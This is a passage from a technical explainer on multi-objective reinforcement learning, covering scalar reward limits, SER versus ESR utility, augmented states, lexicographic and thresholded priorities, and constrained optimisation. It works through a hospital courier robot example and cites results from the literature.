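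Their biological argument is weaker. They pointed out that animals have many drives, such as hunger and thirst, and that how animals trade one off against another changes with circumstances. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) objects that having many drives doesn't refute the hypothesis, because a single reward for food can depend on how hungry the animal is if the state includes its hunger. Vamplew and colleagues allowed that an agent with one reward might develop several internal objectives, much as evolution produced hunger and thirst, but they thought it more practical to design the objectives explicitly.

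Their remaining arguments are about design, and would still apply even if every goal could in principle be written as one reward. An agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt quickly when priorities change, while one that has only received a single number lacks the information to do so. They also found the pebble collector strikingly similar to a well-known thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine enslaves humanity to make paperclips.

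Whether every goal can be written that way depends on what the reward may take into account. A Markov reward depends only on the current step, and *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that some tasks can't be expressed by any such reward. Suppose an agent always passes through two states and has the same two actions in each. The user wants it to take different actions in the two states, in either order. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the rewards for the two actions in the first state, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ those in the second. The acceptable policies earn $x_1 + y_2$ and $x_2 + y_1$, and the unacceptable ones earn $x_1 + y_1$ and $x_2 + y_2$. Both pairs have the same total, so the two acceptable policies can't both earn more than the two unacceptable ones. If the second state also records the first action, a Markov reward can express the task. The paper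 also gives efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward for a given task and environment, or establish that none exists.

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved a limit on what a single Markov reward can express in multi-objective problems. If a Markov reward ranks all policies exactly as the user does, with the same states, actions and discount factor, then some weighted sum of the original rewards does too. So, apart from trivial cases, neither a weighted sum nor any other single Markov reward can express strict priorities, limits on an objective, or the aim of maximising the worst-performing objective. Skalse and Abate compare their theorem to one by the economist John Harsanyi, who showed in 1955 that a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities if the group is indifferent whenever all its members are.

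The theorem is about ranking all policies, which is much harder than making one of them optimal. A designer could make the middle policy optimal by giving the courier a point each time it acted as that policy would, but would have to know the policy in advance. Skalse and Abate also argue that training in complex environments rarely finds the exact optimum, so the reward has to rank the imperfect policies correctly.

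*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) proves that a Markov reward with a discount factor that may vary from step to step can represent preferences only if they satisfy five axioms. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory, and the fifth concerns how a preference between two futures changes when the same step comes before both. Independence, one of the standard four, requires that anyone who prefers $A$ to $B$ also prefers a coin toss between $A$ and $C$ to a coin toss between $B$ and $C$.

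A limit on an average can violate independence. Suppose a firm wants its courier to deliver as many parcels as possible while averaging at least 4 caution points. It prefers middle to fast, because fast breaks the limit. An equal mix of middle and careful averages (2, 7), and an equal mix of fast and careful averages (5, 5). Both mixtures meet the limit and the second delivers more parcels, so the firm's preference reverses. A defender of the reward hypothesis can call the firm's goal irrational. But limits on averages are common in engineering and in budgets, and it seems at least as reasonable to conclude that independence is too strict for such goals.

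A user who accepts the four standard axioms but not the fifth can still have a single reward if it may depend on the whole history. Bowling and colleagues construct it by setting each step's reward to the change in utility at that step. If the user cares about the smaller of the courier's two totals on each shift, the robot earns a point whenever that smaller total rises by one. Calculating this single reward requires a running count of both parcels and caution points. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, observe that much of the interest in rewards has had little to do with what they can express. Markov rewards suit efficient algorithms for planning and learning, but with this history-dependent reward, those algorithms would have to treat every combination of the two totals as a separate state.

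## What changes when preferences are not linear?

With non-linear preferences, the acceptable trade-off between objectives can depend on how much of each has been achieved. A hospital might give up a few of its courier robot's caution points for the first extra parcels, but refuse to give up the last few for a tenth parcel. A non-linear utility function can express this preference and select policies that no weighted sum can. But the designer has to decide when to apply the function, and the Bellman equation, which underlies most reinforcement learning algorithms, no longer holds.

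### Scoring the largest shortfall

The Chebyshev utility function measures how far a policy falls short of an ideal point $\mathbf{z}$, which usually combines the best achievable result on each objective:

$$u(\mathbf{V}) = -\max_i \; w_i\,(z_i - V_i)$$

Only the largest weighted shortfall counts. For the courier, the ideal point is (10, 10), which no policy reaches. With a weight of 0.5 on each objective, the shortfalls are:

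| Policy | Totals | Weighted shortfall on parcels | Weighted shortfall on caution | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | (10, 0) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Careful | (0, 10) | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Middle | (4, 4) | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Of the three policies, middle has the smallest worst shortfall, so it is the best choice. A policy would have to score more than 4 on both parcels and caution to beat it, and neither fast nor careful does. The best choice still depends on the weights. Middle is best when the weight on parcels is between 0.375 and 0.625, fast above that range, and careful below it.

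The function also has weaknesses. It depends on the scale of the rewards, as a weighted sum does, and it can tie a policy with one that dominates it. With equal weights, a policy with totals of (4, 6) would only tie with middle, because its worst shortfall is still six parcels. Designers can break such ties by adding a small weighted sum to the function.

### Does a good shift make up for a bad one?

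With a non-linear function, scalarised expected returns (SER) and expected scalarised returns (ESR) can disagree. SER applies the function to the average result:

$$V^{\pi}_{\text{SER}} = u\left(\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \mathbf{r}_{k+1} \,\middle|\, \pi, \mu\right]\right)$$

ESR averages the utilities of single episodes:

$$V^{\pi}_{\text{ESR}} = \mathbb{E}\left[u\left(\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \mathbf{r}_{k+1}\right) \,\middle|\, \pi, \mu\right]$$

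Suppose the courier's utility is the smaller of its two totals. The coin toss between fast and careful averages (5, 5), so its utility under SER is 5. But each shift ends with either (10, 0) or (0, 10), which both have a utility of 0, so the coin toss has a utility of 0 under ESR. The middle policy earns (4, 4) on every shift and scores 4 under both criteria, so it is worse than the coin toss under SER but better under ESR.

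The same reversal happens with the Chebyshev function. The mixture's average totals fall short by a weighted 2.5 on each objective, which beats middle's 3, but its worst shortfall on any actual shift is 5. SER and ESR can disagree only when results vary between episodes because the policy or the environment involves chance. Functions that favour balance, such as the smaller of two totals, never give a higher value under ESR than under SER. A function that favours extremes can give a higher value under ESR. For example, if utility were the larger of the two totals, the mixture would score 5 under SER and 10 under ESR.

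The right criterion depends on whether a good episode can make up for a bad one. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for the Expected Utility of the Return* (Roijers, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2018) gives the example of a mining company that cares about the average amounts it supplies to its customers, which calls for SER. A treatment plan for a serious illness calls for ESR, because the patient goes through the treatment once and gains nothing from a good average over other patients. *Multi-Objective Categorical Deep Q-Networks* (Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues, 2026) gives two more cases for ESR: rescue robots on a single mission, and government budgets, where the money cannot be recovered afterwards. *Deep Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Utility-Based Infrastructural Maintenance Optimization* (2024) applies ESR to maintenance planning.

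Repeating a task many times is not enough to justify SER. Hayes and colleagues describe a commuter whose employer is flexible about starting times, so early days can offset late ones. If the employer fines every late arrival, the commuter needs ESR, even though the journey is the same every day. *Utility-Based Soft Masking for Continual Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Deschamps, Chaput and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car whose user wants a minimum of both speed and comfort. If the car maximises speed for half the year and comfort for the other half, both averages look excellent, but the user is dissatisfied every day. A rule about caution near patients is also normally meant to hold on every shift, which favours ESR. At least one experiment on ethical limits uses ESR.

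### Why the past starts to matter

Most value-based algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which breaks a long problem into single steps. With one reward, the best value obtainable from a state $s$ is the best combination of the next reward and the value of the next state:

$$V(s) = \max_a \; \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma V(s') \,\middle|\, s, a\right]$$

The equation has no term for rewards the agent has already received. It can leave them out because they add the same amount to the total whatever the agent does next. A linear utility function preserves this property. If $\mathbf{R}^-$ is the total so far and $\mathbf{R}^+$ is the total still to come, both discounted from the start of the episode, then

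$$u(\mathbf{R}^- + \mathbf{R}^+) = u(\mathbf{R}^-) + u(\mathbf{R}^+)$$

and the first term on the right is the same for every action. With a non-linear function the two sides generally differ, so the agent can't find the best action by looking only at the future.

Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, give a two-step example in which utility is again the smaller of the two totals. The first step yields (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability. Either way, it leads to the same state, where one action yields (4, 0) and the other yields (0, 4). Each reward alone has a utility of 0. But an agent that remembers its first reward can choose the action that yields the other, so it finishes every episode with (4, 4) and a utility of 4. An agent that considers only the current state picks the wrong action half the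 time and averages 2, whether or not it chooses at random.

The usual remedy is an augmented state, which combines the state of the environment with the rewards gathered so far:

$$s^A_t = \left(s_t,\; \sum_{k=0}^{t-1} \gamma^k \mathbf{r}_{k+1}\right)$$

Roijers, Steckelmacher and Nowé give the example of a cook who needs two pieces of wood to grill each fish. Suppose the cook is at the river with five time steps left. If the cook has caught two fish, they should walk to the woods, which takes one step and leaves four for gathering wood. If the cook has caught none, they should keep fishing a little longer. The place and time are the same in both cases, so the right choice also depends on the catch so far.

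If each of the courier's two totals can be any whole number from 0 to 10, each original state becomes up to 121 augmented states. Some tasks don't need the extra information because the agent always has the same total when it reaches a given state. Vamplew and Foale mention fully deterministic environments and tasks that give rewards only at the end as examples, though value-based algorithms may still need the total in their calculations.

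Non-linearity also affects reward shaping, where a designer adds small extra rewards to guide the agent during training. With a single reward, certain kinds of shaping leave the best policy unchanged. Vamplew and colleagues warn that this may not hold when a non-linear function combines the extra rewards with the real ones, and suggest treating the shaping reward as a separate objective.

### Q-learning and the ship that never arrived

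To handle non-linear utility, multi-objective Q-learning stores a vector of estimates for each action in each augmented state. At every step, the agent adds the rewards gathered so far to each action's vector, applies the utility function to the sums, and usually takes the action with the highest utility. It then moves that action's stored vector towards the reward it received plus the discounted vector for the best next action. Under SER with random rewards, the agent instead totals the average rewards it has learned to expect from past steps, because a lucky reward in one episode doesn't change the long-run average.

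*An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) tests this algorithm on a task called Space Traders. A ship travels from planet A to planet B and back, and on each leg it can take an indirect route, take a direct route or teleport. The indirect route is slow but always safe, the direct route fails 10% of the time, and teleporting fails 15% of the time. The user wants the round trip to be as short as possible while succeeding at least 88% of the time, which is a case of thresholded lexicographic ordering. The best policy is to go out directly and return indirectly, which succeeds 90% of the time and takes 14.5 time units on average. The algorithm found this policy in only 1 of 20 runs. In 13 runs it learned to go out indirectly and return directly, which is just as safe but takes 19.9 units.

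The mistake happens at planet B. The agent gets its reward for success only at the end of the round trip, so its success total at B is zero however it got there. From B, the direct route succeeds 90% of the time, which meets the 88% requirement, and is faster than the indirect route, so the agent always returns directly. If it also went out directly, the whole trip would succeed only 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so it has to take the indirect route out.

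Under SER, the right choice at B depends on ships that failed before reaching B, because SER averages over all episodes. An augmented state does not solve this, since it records only the current episode. This particular problem does not arise under ESR, because each trip has its own utility and a failed trip has no effect on the best choice in another.

The agent also had trouble with noisy estimates. With a hard threshold, a small error can make an unacceptable policy look acceptable. In one run of a modified version of the algorithm, a few lucky trips in a row made the policy with the 81% success rate look best for a while. To separate this problem from the first, Ding and colleagues repeated the experiments with learning steps that shrank to zero, which lets the estimates settle. They also tried three repairs:

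| Method | Runs that found the best policy | With shrinking steps | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic algorithm | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 | Settles on the slower policy |
| Reward of −1 for every failed trip | 10 of 20 | 20 of 20 | Found it in 0 of 20 runs after an extra stop delayed the penalty |
| Statistics from all episodes | 15 of 20 | 20 of 20 | Found it in 0 of 20 runs after the two planets' travel times changed places |
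| Commitment to a complete policy at the start | 14 of 20 | 20 of 20 | The number of policies grows exponentially |

Removing the noise made the basic algorithm reliably wrong, so noise can't be the main cause of its failure. Only the last method removes the cause of the failure, by choosing between whole policies, but the number of policies grows quickly with the number of states. Space Traders has two states and three actions, which give nine deterministic policies, while a task with 20 states and three actions would have about 3.5 billion. The experiments cover only one tiny task and one utility function, whose threshold makes it unusually sensitive to noise. However, the problem at planet B can arise whenever a non-linear function is applied to an average over episodes that take different paths.

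### Learning from whole episodes

Storing average future rewards doesn't work for ESR when results are random, because the averages would give the courier's coin toss a value of 5 instead of 0. An ESR algorithm needs either the results of complete episodes or the probability of each possible result.

Roijers, Steckelmacher and Nowé took the first option in Expected Utility Policy Gradient (EUPG), which they believed was the first learning method for this criterion. A neural network $\pi$ outputs a probability for each action. The agent plays a full episode, calculates the utility of its total, and adjusts the network to reduce the following loss:

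$$L(\pi) = -\sum_t u(\mathbf{R}^-_t + \mathbf{R}^+_t)\,\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, \mathbf{R}^-_t, t)$$

Here $\mathbf{R}^-_t$ and $\mathbf{R}^+_t$ are the rewards before and after step $t$. Their sum is the episode's total, so every action in an episode gets the same credit, and actions from high-utility episodes become more likely.

Past rewards appear twice in this formula, inside the utility function and as an input to the network. The researchers removed each use in turn. In the fishing task, versions whose network received past rewards did much better. In a random task with 100 states and four objectives, that input made little difference, but leaving past rewards out of the utility function hurt performance badly.

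EUPG can learn only after an episode ends, and its results vary a lot by chance. In 2023 Mathieu Reymond and colleagues introduced Multi-Objective Categorical Actor-Critic (MOCAC), which can learn during an episode. The actor is a policy network like EUPG's, and the critic is a second network that predicts a probability for each point on a grid of possible future reward vectors. To evaluate a situation, the algorithm adds the rewards so far to every point on the grid, applies the utility function to each sum, and averages the results by probability. This gives the expected utility, which the algorithm couldn't calculate if the critic predicted only an average vector.

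Chouaki and colleagues use a similar grid in a value-based method, MO-CDQN, which predicts a separate distribution for each action. They compared it with EUPG and MOCAC on six benchmark tasks. MO-CDQN learned better policies, even though the older methods had twice as many training steps. In the fishing task, it needed fewer than 100,000 training steps, while MOCAC needed more than 200,000 to achieve similar results. In a task where a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill, MO-CDQN's policy reached the top in fewer than 110 steps, while the other methods' policies took more than 160.

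The grid is also MO-CDQN's main weakness, because its size grows exponentially with the number of objectives. With 21 points per objective, two objectives need 441 points and four need 194,481. The method also can't handle continuous actions, such as steering angles, without dividing them into a fixed set of options.

Chouaki and colleagues prove that their method finds an optimal policy when $\gamma K < 1$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and utility changes at most $K$ times as fast as the rewards. If utility is the smaller of two totals, $K = 1$, so the condition holds whenever $\gamma < 1$. A function that jumps at a threshold has no finite $K$, so the guarantee never covers it. The guarantee also doesn't cover some of the paper's own tests at any ordinary discount factor. One of them multiplies three totals that each range up to 4, so $K$ is 16. The good results on these tests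 are evidence that the method can work outside the proven range.

Two other 2025 papers address ESR. Peng, Tian and Fain, in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, offer an approach with a provable approximation guarantee. Peng, Pauwels and Baier, in *Multi-objective utility actor critic with utility critic for nonlinear utility function*, criticise EUPG and MOCAC for high variance, slow learning and too many settings to tune, and propose a critic for utility.

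### Rewards after deployment

An ordinary agent needs rewards only while it is learning, so its designers can switch off the reward signal once its policy is fixed. Vamplew and Foale point out that an agent with an augmented state still needs the signal after training, because its choice of action depends on the rewards it has accumulated. They say earlier researchers overlooked this because they concentrated on performance during training.

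Video games and simulators still provide rewards after training, but a physical robot's rewards can be harder to measure. Researchers have trained robots to fold clothes and open doors using thermal cameras, motion-capture sensors and accelerometers to measure success. After training, a robot with a single reward can work without this equipment, but one with an augmented state can't, because it still needs to measure its rewards. Even with the equipment in place, a broken reward sensor could leave the robot unable to follow its policy while its cameras still work. For the courier, a hospital would need a way to measure caution during every shift, not only in the training area.

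Vamplew and Foale suggest training a model to predict rewards from states and actions. This should be easier than learning a reward from human preferences, because the designers have recorded examples of the true rewards. The approach fits SER fairly naturally, since the agent may already be using expected rewards in its running total.

Under ESR, replacing observed rewards with predicted ones can fail. In the two-step example, a model would predict the average first reward, (2, 2), when the true reward is always (4, 0) or (0, 4). The agent would face a total it never met in training and couldn't tell which action to take next, so its average utility would fall from 4 to 2. A different first action that guarantees a total of (3, 3) would be worse if the agent could observe its rewards, but better if it couldn't. Designers who expect to lose the reward signal should therefore use the predicted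 rewards during training as well, so that the agent learns a policy suited to the information it will have.

### Effects on several timescales

SER and ESR leave out harm that depends on what happens in a single step. Mertens and colleagues call the third possibility returns of scalarised rewards (RSR), which applies the utility function to each step's reward and then adds up the results:

$$V^{\pi}_{\text{RSR}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k u(\mathbf{r}_{k+1}) \,\middle|\, \pi, \mu\right]$$

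RSR produces an ordinary single reward, so standard algorithms can maximise it. In an example with three workers handling toxic substances, utility depends on the daily dose under RSR, the monthly total under ESR and the long-run average under SER. The example models a 30-day month in which utility drops sharply around a daily dose of 25 or a monthly total of 400. On the most toxic task, the most skilled worker receives an average dose of about 17.5 a day, which is safe by the daily standard but adds up to about 525 over the month. The least skilled worker would receive about 56 a day on the same task.

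Each criterion produced a different schedule. Under RSR, the workers mostly stayed on the tasks that suited their skills. Under ESR, they rotated, which kept everyone's monthly total near 400, but they sometimes exceeded the daily limit. Under SER, the two more skilled workers rotated to stay under the threshold, at the expense of the third. Mertens and colleagues then searched for a policy that maximised the product of the utilities for all three timescales. Its schedule gave the least skilled worker the most toxic task even more often than the SER schedule did.

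The paper concludes that the company needs more workers or better protection, and that researchers need algorithms that handle several timescales at once. The experiment is a small demonstration with three random seeds, and it uses a different algorithm for each criterion, so some of the differences may come from the algorithms. The utility functions may also explain why the third worker fared so badly, because each adds up the three workers' scores. Keeping two workers safe can therefore outweigh serious harm to the third. Scoring each schedule by its worst-off worker would prevent this, but multiplying across timescales doesn't.

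## How can one objective take priority over another?

A hospital may decide that no number of extra parcels can make up for its courier robot endangering a patient. A weighted sum can't represent this priority, because at any fixed rate enough parcels will outweigh the danger. The two main alternatives are to rank the objectives, so that a lower one counts only when the higher ones are tied or satisfied, and to maximise one objective while keeping the others within stated limits. These methods can lead to different behaviour even in the small courier problem, where the three policies are fast (10 extra parcels, 0 caution points), careful (0 parcels, 10 points) and middle (4 parcels, 4 points).

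### Strict order

A lexicographic ordering compares value vectors as a dictionary compares words. The first objective on which two policies differ decides between them, and the later ones are irrelevant:

$$\mathbf{V} >_{\text{lex}} \mathbf{V}' \iff \exists k: \; V_1 = V'_1, \dots, V_{k-1} = V'_{k-1} \text{ and } V_k > V'_k$$

The courier's best policy is the careful one if caution comes first and the fast one if parcels come first. With caution first, a new policy that delivered 1,000 parcels and scored 9.9 on caution would still rank below the careful one.

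Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, work out which assumptions lead to such preferences. Under the continuity axiom of expected utility theory, if a person prefers A to B and B to C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. Suppose A is a shift with many deliveries, B is a shift with few, and C is a shift in which the robot injures a patient. If the hospital regards an injury as infinitely bad, no such lottery exists. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of C makes the lottery worse than B, and with no chance of C the lottery is just A, which is better than B. Hausner proved in 1954 that someone who gives up continuity but keeps the other axioms still maximises expected utility, except that the utilities are vectors in lexicographic order. Shakerinava and colleagues extend this theorem to sequences of decisions. They also show that with a single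 infinitely bad outcome, two numbers are enough: the probability of avoiding it, and the expected utility if the agent avoids it.

A strict order can lead to extreme behaviour. Every trip down a hospital corridor carries some risk, so a robot whose first priority is minimising the probability of injury should never leave its charging bay if staying there is even slightly safer. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that a strict order suits only objectives that can't be traded off, and that these may be less common in practice.

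A strict order also tends to make the lower objectives irrelevant, since they matter only when several policies tie for best on the higher ones, and exact ties are rare when rewards are finely graded or noisy. Ties are common in some games, however. In *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning* (1998), Gabor, Kalmar and Szepesvari trained a program to play tic-tac-toe with winning as the first objective and finishing quickly as the second. Against opponents that sometimes moved at random, it won in about 3.3 steps on average, compared with 4.2 for a program trained only to win.

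### Thresholds and slack

The usual remedy is to ignore further gains in an objective once there is enough of it. Gabor and colleagues illustrated this with Leibniz's ass, a hungry animal standing halfway between two plates of food. If it walks to one plate, somebody may steal the other. Unwilling to lose either plate, it stays in the middle and starves. Gabor and colleagues counted food only up to the amount the ass needs to survive. Among the policies that provide this amount, the best is the one that loses the fewest plates.

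This is a thresholded lexicographic ordering. Before comparing two policies on a higher-priority objective $i$, the designer replaces each total $V_i$ with $\min(V_i, \tau_i)$, where $\tau_i$ is the threshold. The last objective has no threshold. With a threshold of 4 caution points, the courier's caution totals become 0 for fast, 4 for careful and 4 for middle. Careful and middle tie on caution, and middle delivers four more parcels, so middle is best. With a threshold of 5, careful is best again. No policy can reach a threshold of 12, but the ordering still ranks careful first because it comes closest.

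Instead of a threshold, a designer can set a slack, which is how far an objective may fall below its best possible level. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, compare two travellers. One needs to arrive within 30 minutes, which is a threshold. The other accepts a journey up to 20% slower than the fastest, which is a slack. For the courier, a slack of 6 caution points has the same effect as a threshold of 4, because the best possible total is 10. If the hospital changed its corridors so that the courier could earn up to 20 caution points, the threshold would still be 4, but the slack would require 14.

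Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, built slack into a planning algorithm. An agent makes many decisions, so it can't use up the whole slack $\delta$ on each one. They let each decision give up at most $\eta$, which limits the total loss to

$$\eta + \gamma\eta + \gamma^2\eta + \dots = \frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}$$

Setting $\eta = (1-\gamma)\delta$ keeps this total within $\delta$. The guarantee is very conservative because it assumes that every decision loses as much as it may. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a slack of 6 caution points, each decision may give up only 0.06 points. A robot that earns caution in whole points could never use its slack, because skipping even one slow crossing would lose more than that. Wray and colleagues note that designers can relax the bound in practice, and Tercan and Prabhu agree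 that it is usually too tight to express what users want.

The 2015 algorithm also lets the ranking depend on the situation. Wray and colleagues tested it on maps of ten American cities, with a car that can drive itself on main roads. Travel time comes first while the driver is alert, with ten seconds of slack to allow some self-driving, and avoiding fatigue comes first when the driver is tired. In an example from Boston, the algorithm gave the alert driver a more direct route and the tired driver a longer one on which the car could drive itself. On most of the larger maps, the algorithm took slightly longer than planning with a weighted sum. For New York, it took about 16,200 seconds on an ordinary processor, compared with about 14,500 for the weighted sum. The algorithm's convergence proof relies on an assumption about how the groups of states with different rankings affect one another,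 which may not hold in every problem.

### Eliminating actions one objective at a time

Learning algorithms can apply a ranking to single actions. For each objective $i$, the agent keeps an estimate $Q_i(s,a)$ of the reward that will follow action $a$ in state $s$. It starts with the set $A_1(s)$ of all available actions and narrows it down:

$$A_{i+1}(s) = \left\{ a \in A_i(s) \;\middle|\; Q_i(s,a) \geq \max_{a' \in A_i(s)} Q_i(s,a') - \tau \right\}$$

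Here $\tau$ is a small tolerance rather than a threshold. The courier would first discard every action that is clearly worse for caution, then choose the remaining action with the most future parcels.

The agent also has to respect the ranking when it updates its estimates. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use this rule, in which $\alpha$ is the size of the learning step:

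$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(s,a) + \alpha\left(r_i + \gamma \max_{a' \in A_i(s')} Q_i(s',a')\right)$$

Ordinary Q-learning takes the maximum over all actions, but here the maximum covers only the actions that remain after the comparison on higher-priority objectives. If it covered all actions, the estimate for parcels would assume that the robot could ignore caution from the next step onwards.

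Skalse and colleagues prove that the method converges to a lexicographically optimal policy under the usual conditions for Q-learning, provided the tolerance is above zero but smaller than the smallest difference between any two actions' true values. They call this condition quite strong, since nobody knows those differences in advance. Taken literally, it even excludes exact ties, which are the only cases where lower objectives matter, so it presumably applies only to values that differ. For larger tolerances, they prove that the total for the first objective ends up at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$ below the best possible. This bound adds up small concessions in the same way as the slack calculation. With a discount factor of 0.99, a tolerance of 0.06 could lower the courier's caution total by up to 6 points.

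Researchers still use elimination in new settings. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) applies it to a first objective that measures the worst cost at any single step, so the state must include the worst cost so far. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) ranks avoiding norm violations above earning the ordinary reward.

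### Why thresholded Q-learning can fail

Thresholded Q-learning works similarly, but clips the estimates for the higher-priority objectives. As *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes, the agent compares actions by $\min(\tau_i, Q_i(s,a))$, where $\tau_i$ is again the threshold. In the original version, by Gabor and colleagues, the agent learns the clipped values directly, which they warned might miss the best policy.

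Suppose the ass needs 10 meals, and a policy leads with equal probability to a future with 20 meals or one with none. Its average is 10, so it meets the threshold. But the update clips the 20 to 10 before averaging, so the estimate is 5, and the algorithm may reject a policy that is good enough. *gTLO* (2022) describes an alternative in which the agent learns unclipped values and clips them only when it chooses an action.

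Either way, a courier that already has its 4 caution points still tries to collect another 4 unless its state includes past rewards. The Space Traders experiments showed that including past rewards doesn't always solve the problem.

Tercan and Prabhu found another failure in a simple maze. The agent's first objective is to reach the exit, and its second is to avoid bad tiles. In this example, the agent receives a reward of 100 at the exit and nothing on the way, and the threshold for the first objective is also 100. With a discount factor of 0.9, stepping into the exit is worth 100, the step before that is worth 90, and earlier steps are worth less. Only the last step meets the threshold, so everywhere else the agent still maximizes its first objective and takes the shortest route, which crosses the bad tiles.

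Without discounting, every action is worth 100 on the first objective, because the agent could still reach the exit afterwards. The actions therefore tie, and the agent only has to avoid bad tiles, which it can do forever without reaching the exit. Tercan and Prabhu argue that earlier experiments didn't reveal this problem because their second objective was to save time, which gave the agent a reason to finish. Adjusting the threshold doesn't help in general, because no single threshold suits every distance from the exit.

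### Changing the policy directly

Later methods avoid some of these problems by adjusting the whole policy instead of ranking actions in each state. In a policy-gradient method, the gradient of an objective shows how to change the policy's parameters to improve that objective fastest. Suppose the courier would deliver more parcels if the designer raised one parameter by 3 and lowered another by 1, but lowering the second would reduce caution. The agent can still raise the first and leave the second alone. In general, it looks for the direction $d$ closest to the gradient of the lower objective that satisfies

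$$g_i \cdot d \geq 0 \quad \text{for every higher objective } i$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of objective $i$. This adjustment is called projection.

Changing the policy's parameters in a direction that leaves caution unchanged at first can still reduce it over a full step, because the effect of the parameters may be nonlinear. Tercan and Prabhu therefore add a safety margin, so that each step also slightly improves the higher-ranked objectives. Their algorithm improves the highest-ranked objective that is below its threshold, while protecting those ranked above it. It can solve the following two maze problems, but not reliably. In the maze that thresholded Q-learning fails to solve, 4 of 10 training runs found a policy that succeeded at least 90% of the time. In another maze, where avoiding bad tiles came first, 7 of 10 did.

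Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) suggest one reason in *LPPG-RL*. Early in training, an agent may spend most of its time near a low-priority goal and get misleading estimates for the high-priority ones. Their method regularly drops the lower objectives at random, so the agent also practises the higher ones alone. They tested it on a robot that has to stay on a map, avoid an obstacle and then reach one or two goals. Tercan and Prabhu's method and a policy-gradient method from Skalse and colleagues both reached the single goal but failed to avoid the obstacle. The new method completed every task, and when the researchers swapped the priorities of the two goals, the robot changed its route accordingly. It failed without the random dropping, so projection alone was not enough. The tests cover only a simple two-dimensional map with a fixed ranking.

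### Limits on cost

A constrained Markov decision process has one reward to maximise and one or more costs to keep under stated limits:

$$\max_{\pi} \; V_{\text{reward}}^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_{\text{cost},i}^{\pi} \leq d_i \;\text{ for every cost } i$$

The values are expected totals. If the hospital wants the robot to deliver as many parcels as possible while averaging at least 4 of the 10 possible caution points, it can count each missed point as a cost and limit the average total cost to 6.

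Among the courier's three policies, middle meets this limit with the most parcels, but a mixture does better. If the robot plays fast with probability $p$ and careful otherwise, it averages $10p$ parcels and $10(1-p)$ caution points. The limit requires $p \leq 0.6$, so the best mixture of the two plays fast on 60% of shifts and careful on 40%, averaging 6 parcels and 4 caution points. Including middle can't improve on this, because parcels and caution points add up to 10 under fast and careful but only 8 under middle. Any mixture that averages at least 4 caution points therefore averages at most 6 parcels. A threshold of 4 applied to averages would select the same mixture. This mixture meets the hospital's limit on average, but the robot earns no caution points on 60% of shifts.

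This doesn't happen under a strict order. If caution comes first, any chance of playing fast lowers the average below 10, so playing carefully remains the only best policy. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, when the problem is finite and future rewards are discounted, a strict order always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, depends only on the current state and is best from every starting state. A constrained problem may have no such policy. They trace the difference to the independence axiom, which strict orders satisfy but limits on averages can violate.

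Strict orders and limits also differ when the designer doesn't know what is achievable. Suppose the courier has to cross a ward where every route passes some patients. A limit of zero encounters leaves no acceptable policy, while a limit of ten may allow more than necessary. Under a strict order that puts avoiding patients first, the courier takes the route with the fewest encounters. Skalse and colleagues recommend a strict order for designers who want a policy that is as safe as possible but don't know how safe that is.

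A designer can also combine the two approaches. Tercan and Prabhu point out that if all the thresholds can be met together, their ranking no longer matters, and the problem becomes an ordinary constrained one. If they can't, the designer can add the thresholds one at a time, starting with the most important, until the next one can't be met.

### Finding the right penalty

The most common way to solve a constrained problem is to turn the limit into a penalty and adjust its size during training. For the courier, the Lagrangian is

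$$L(\pi, \lambda) = V_{\text{parcels}}^{\pi} + \lambda\left(V_{\text{caution}}^{\pi} - 4\right), \qquad \lambda \geq 0$$

where $\lambda$ is called the multiplier. To see why this represents the limit, fix a policy and choose $\lambda$ to make $L$ as small as possible. If the policy averages fewer than 4 caution points, the bracket is negative, so a larger multiplier can lower $L$ without end. If it averages 4 or more, the lowest value comes at $\lambda = 0$, where $L$ is just the number of parcels. The constrained problem is therefore the same as maximising this lowest value over all policies:

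$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\lambda \geq 0} L(\pi, \lambda)$$

Algorithms usually reverse the order by finding the best policy for a given multiplier and then adjusting the multiplier. For the courier, this gives the same answer as long as it may mix its policies at random.

For a fixed multiplier, the problem is an ordinary weighted sum. Leaving out the constant $4\lambda$, which is the same for every policy, the scores are:

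| Multiplier | Fast | Careful | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 12 |

Fast is best below a multiplier of 1 and careful is best above it. At 1, both score 10 and middle scores 8. No multiplier makes middle the best, for the same reason that no weight does.

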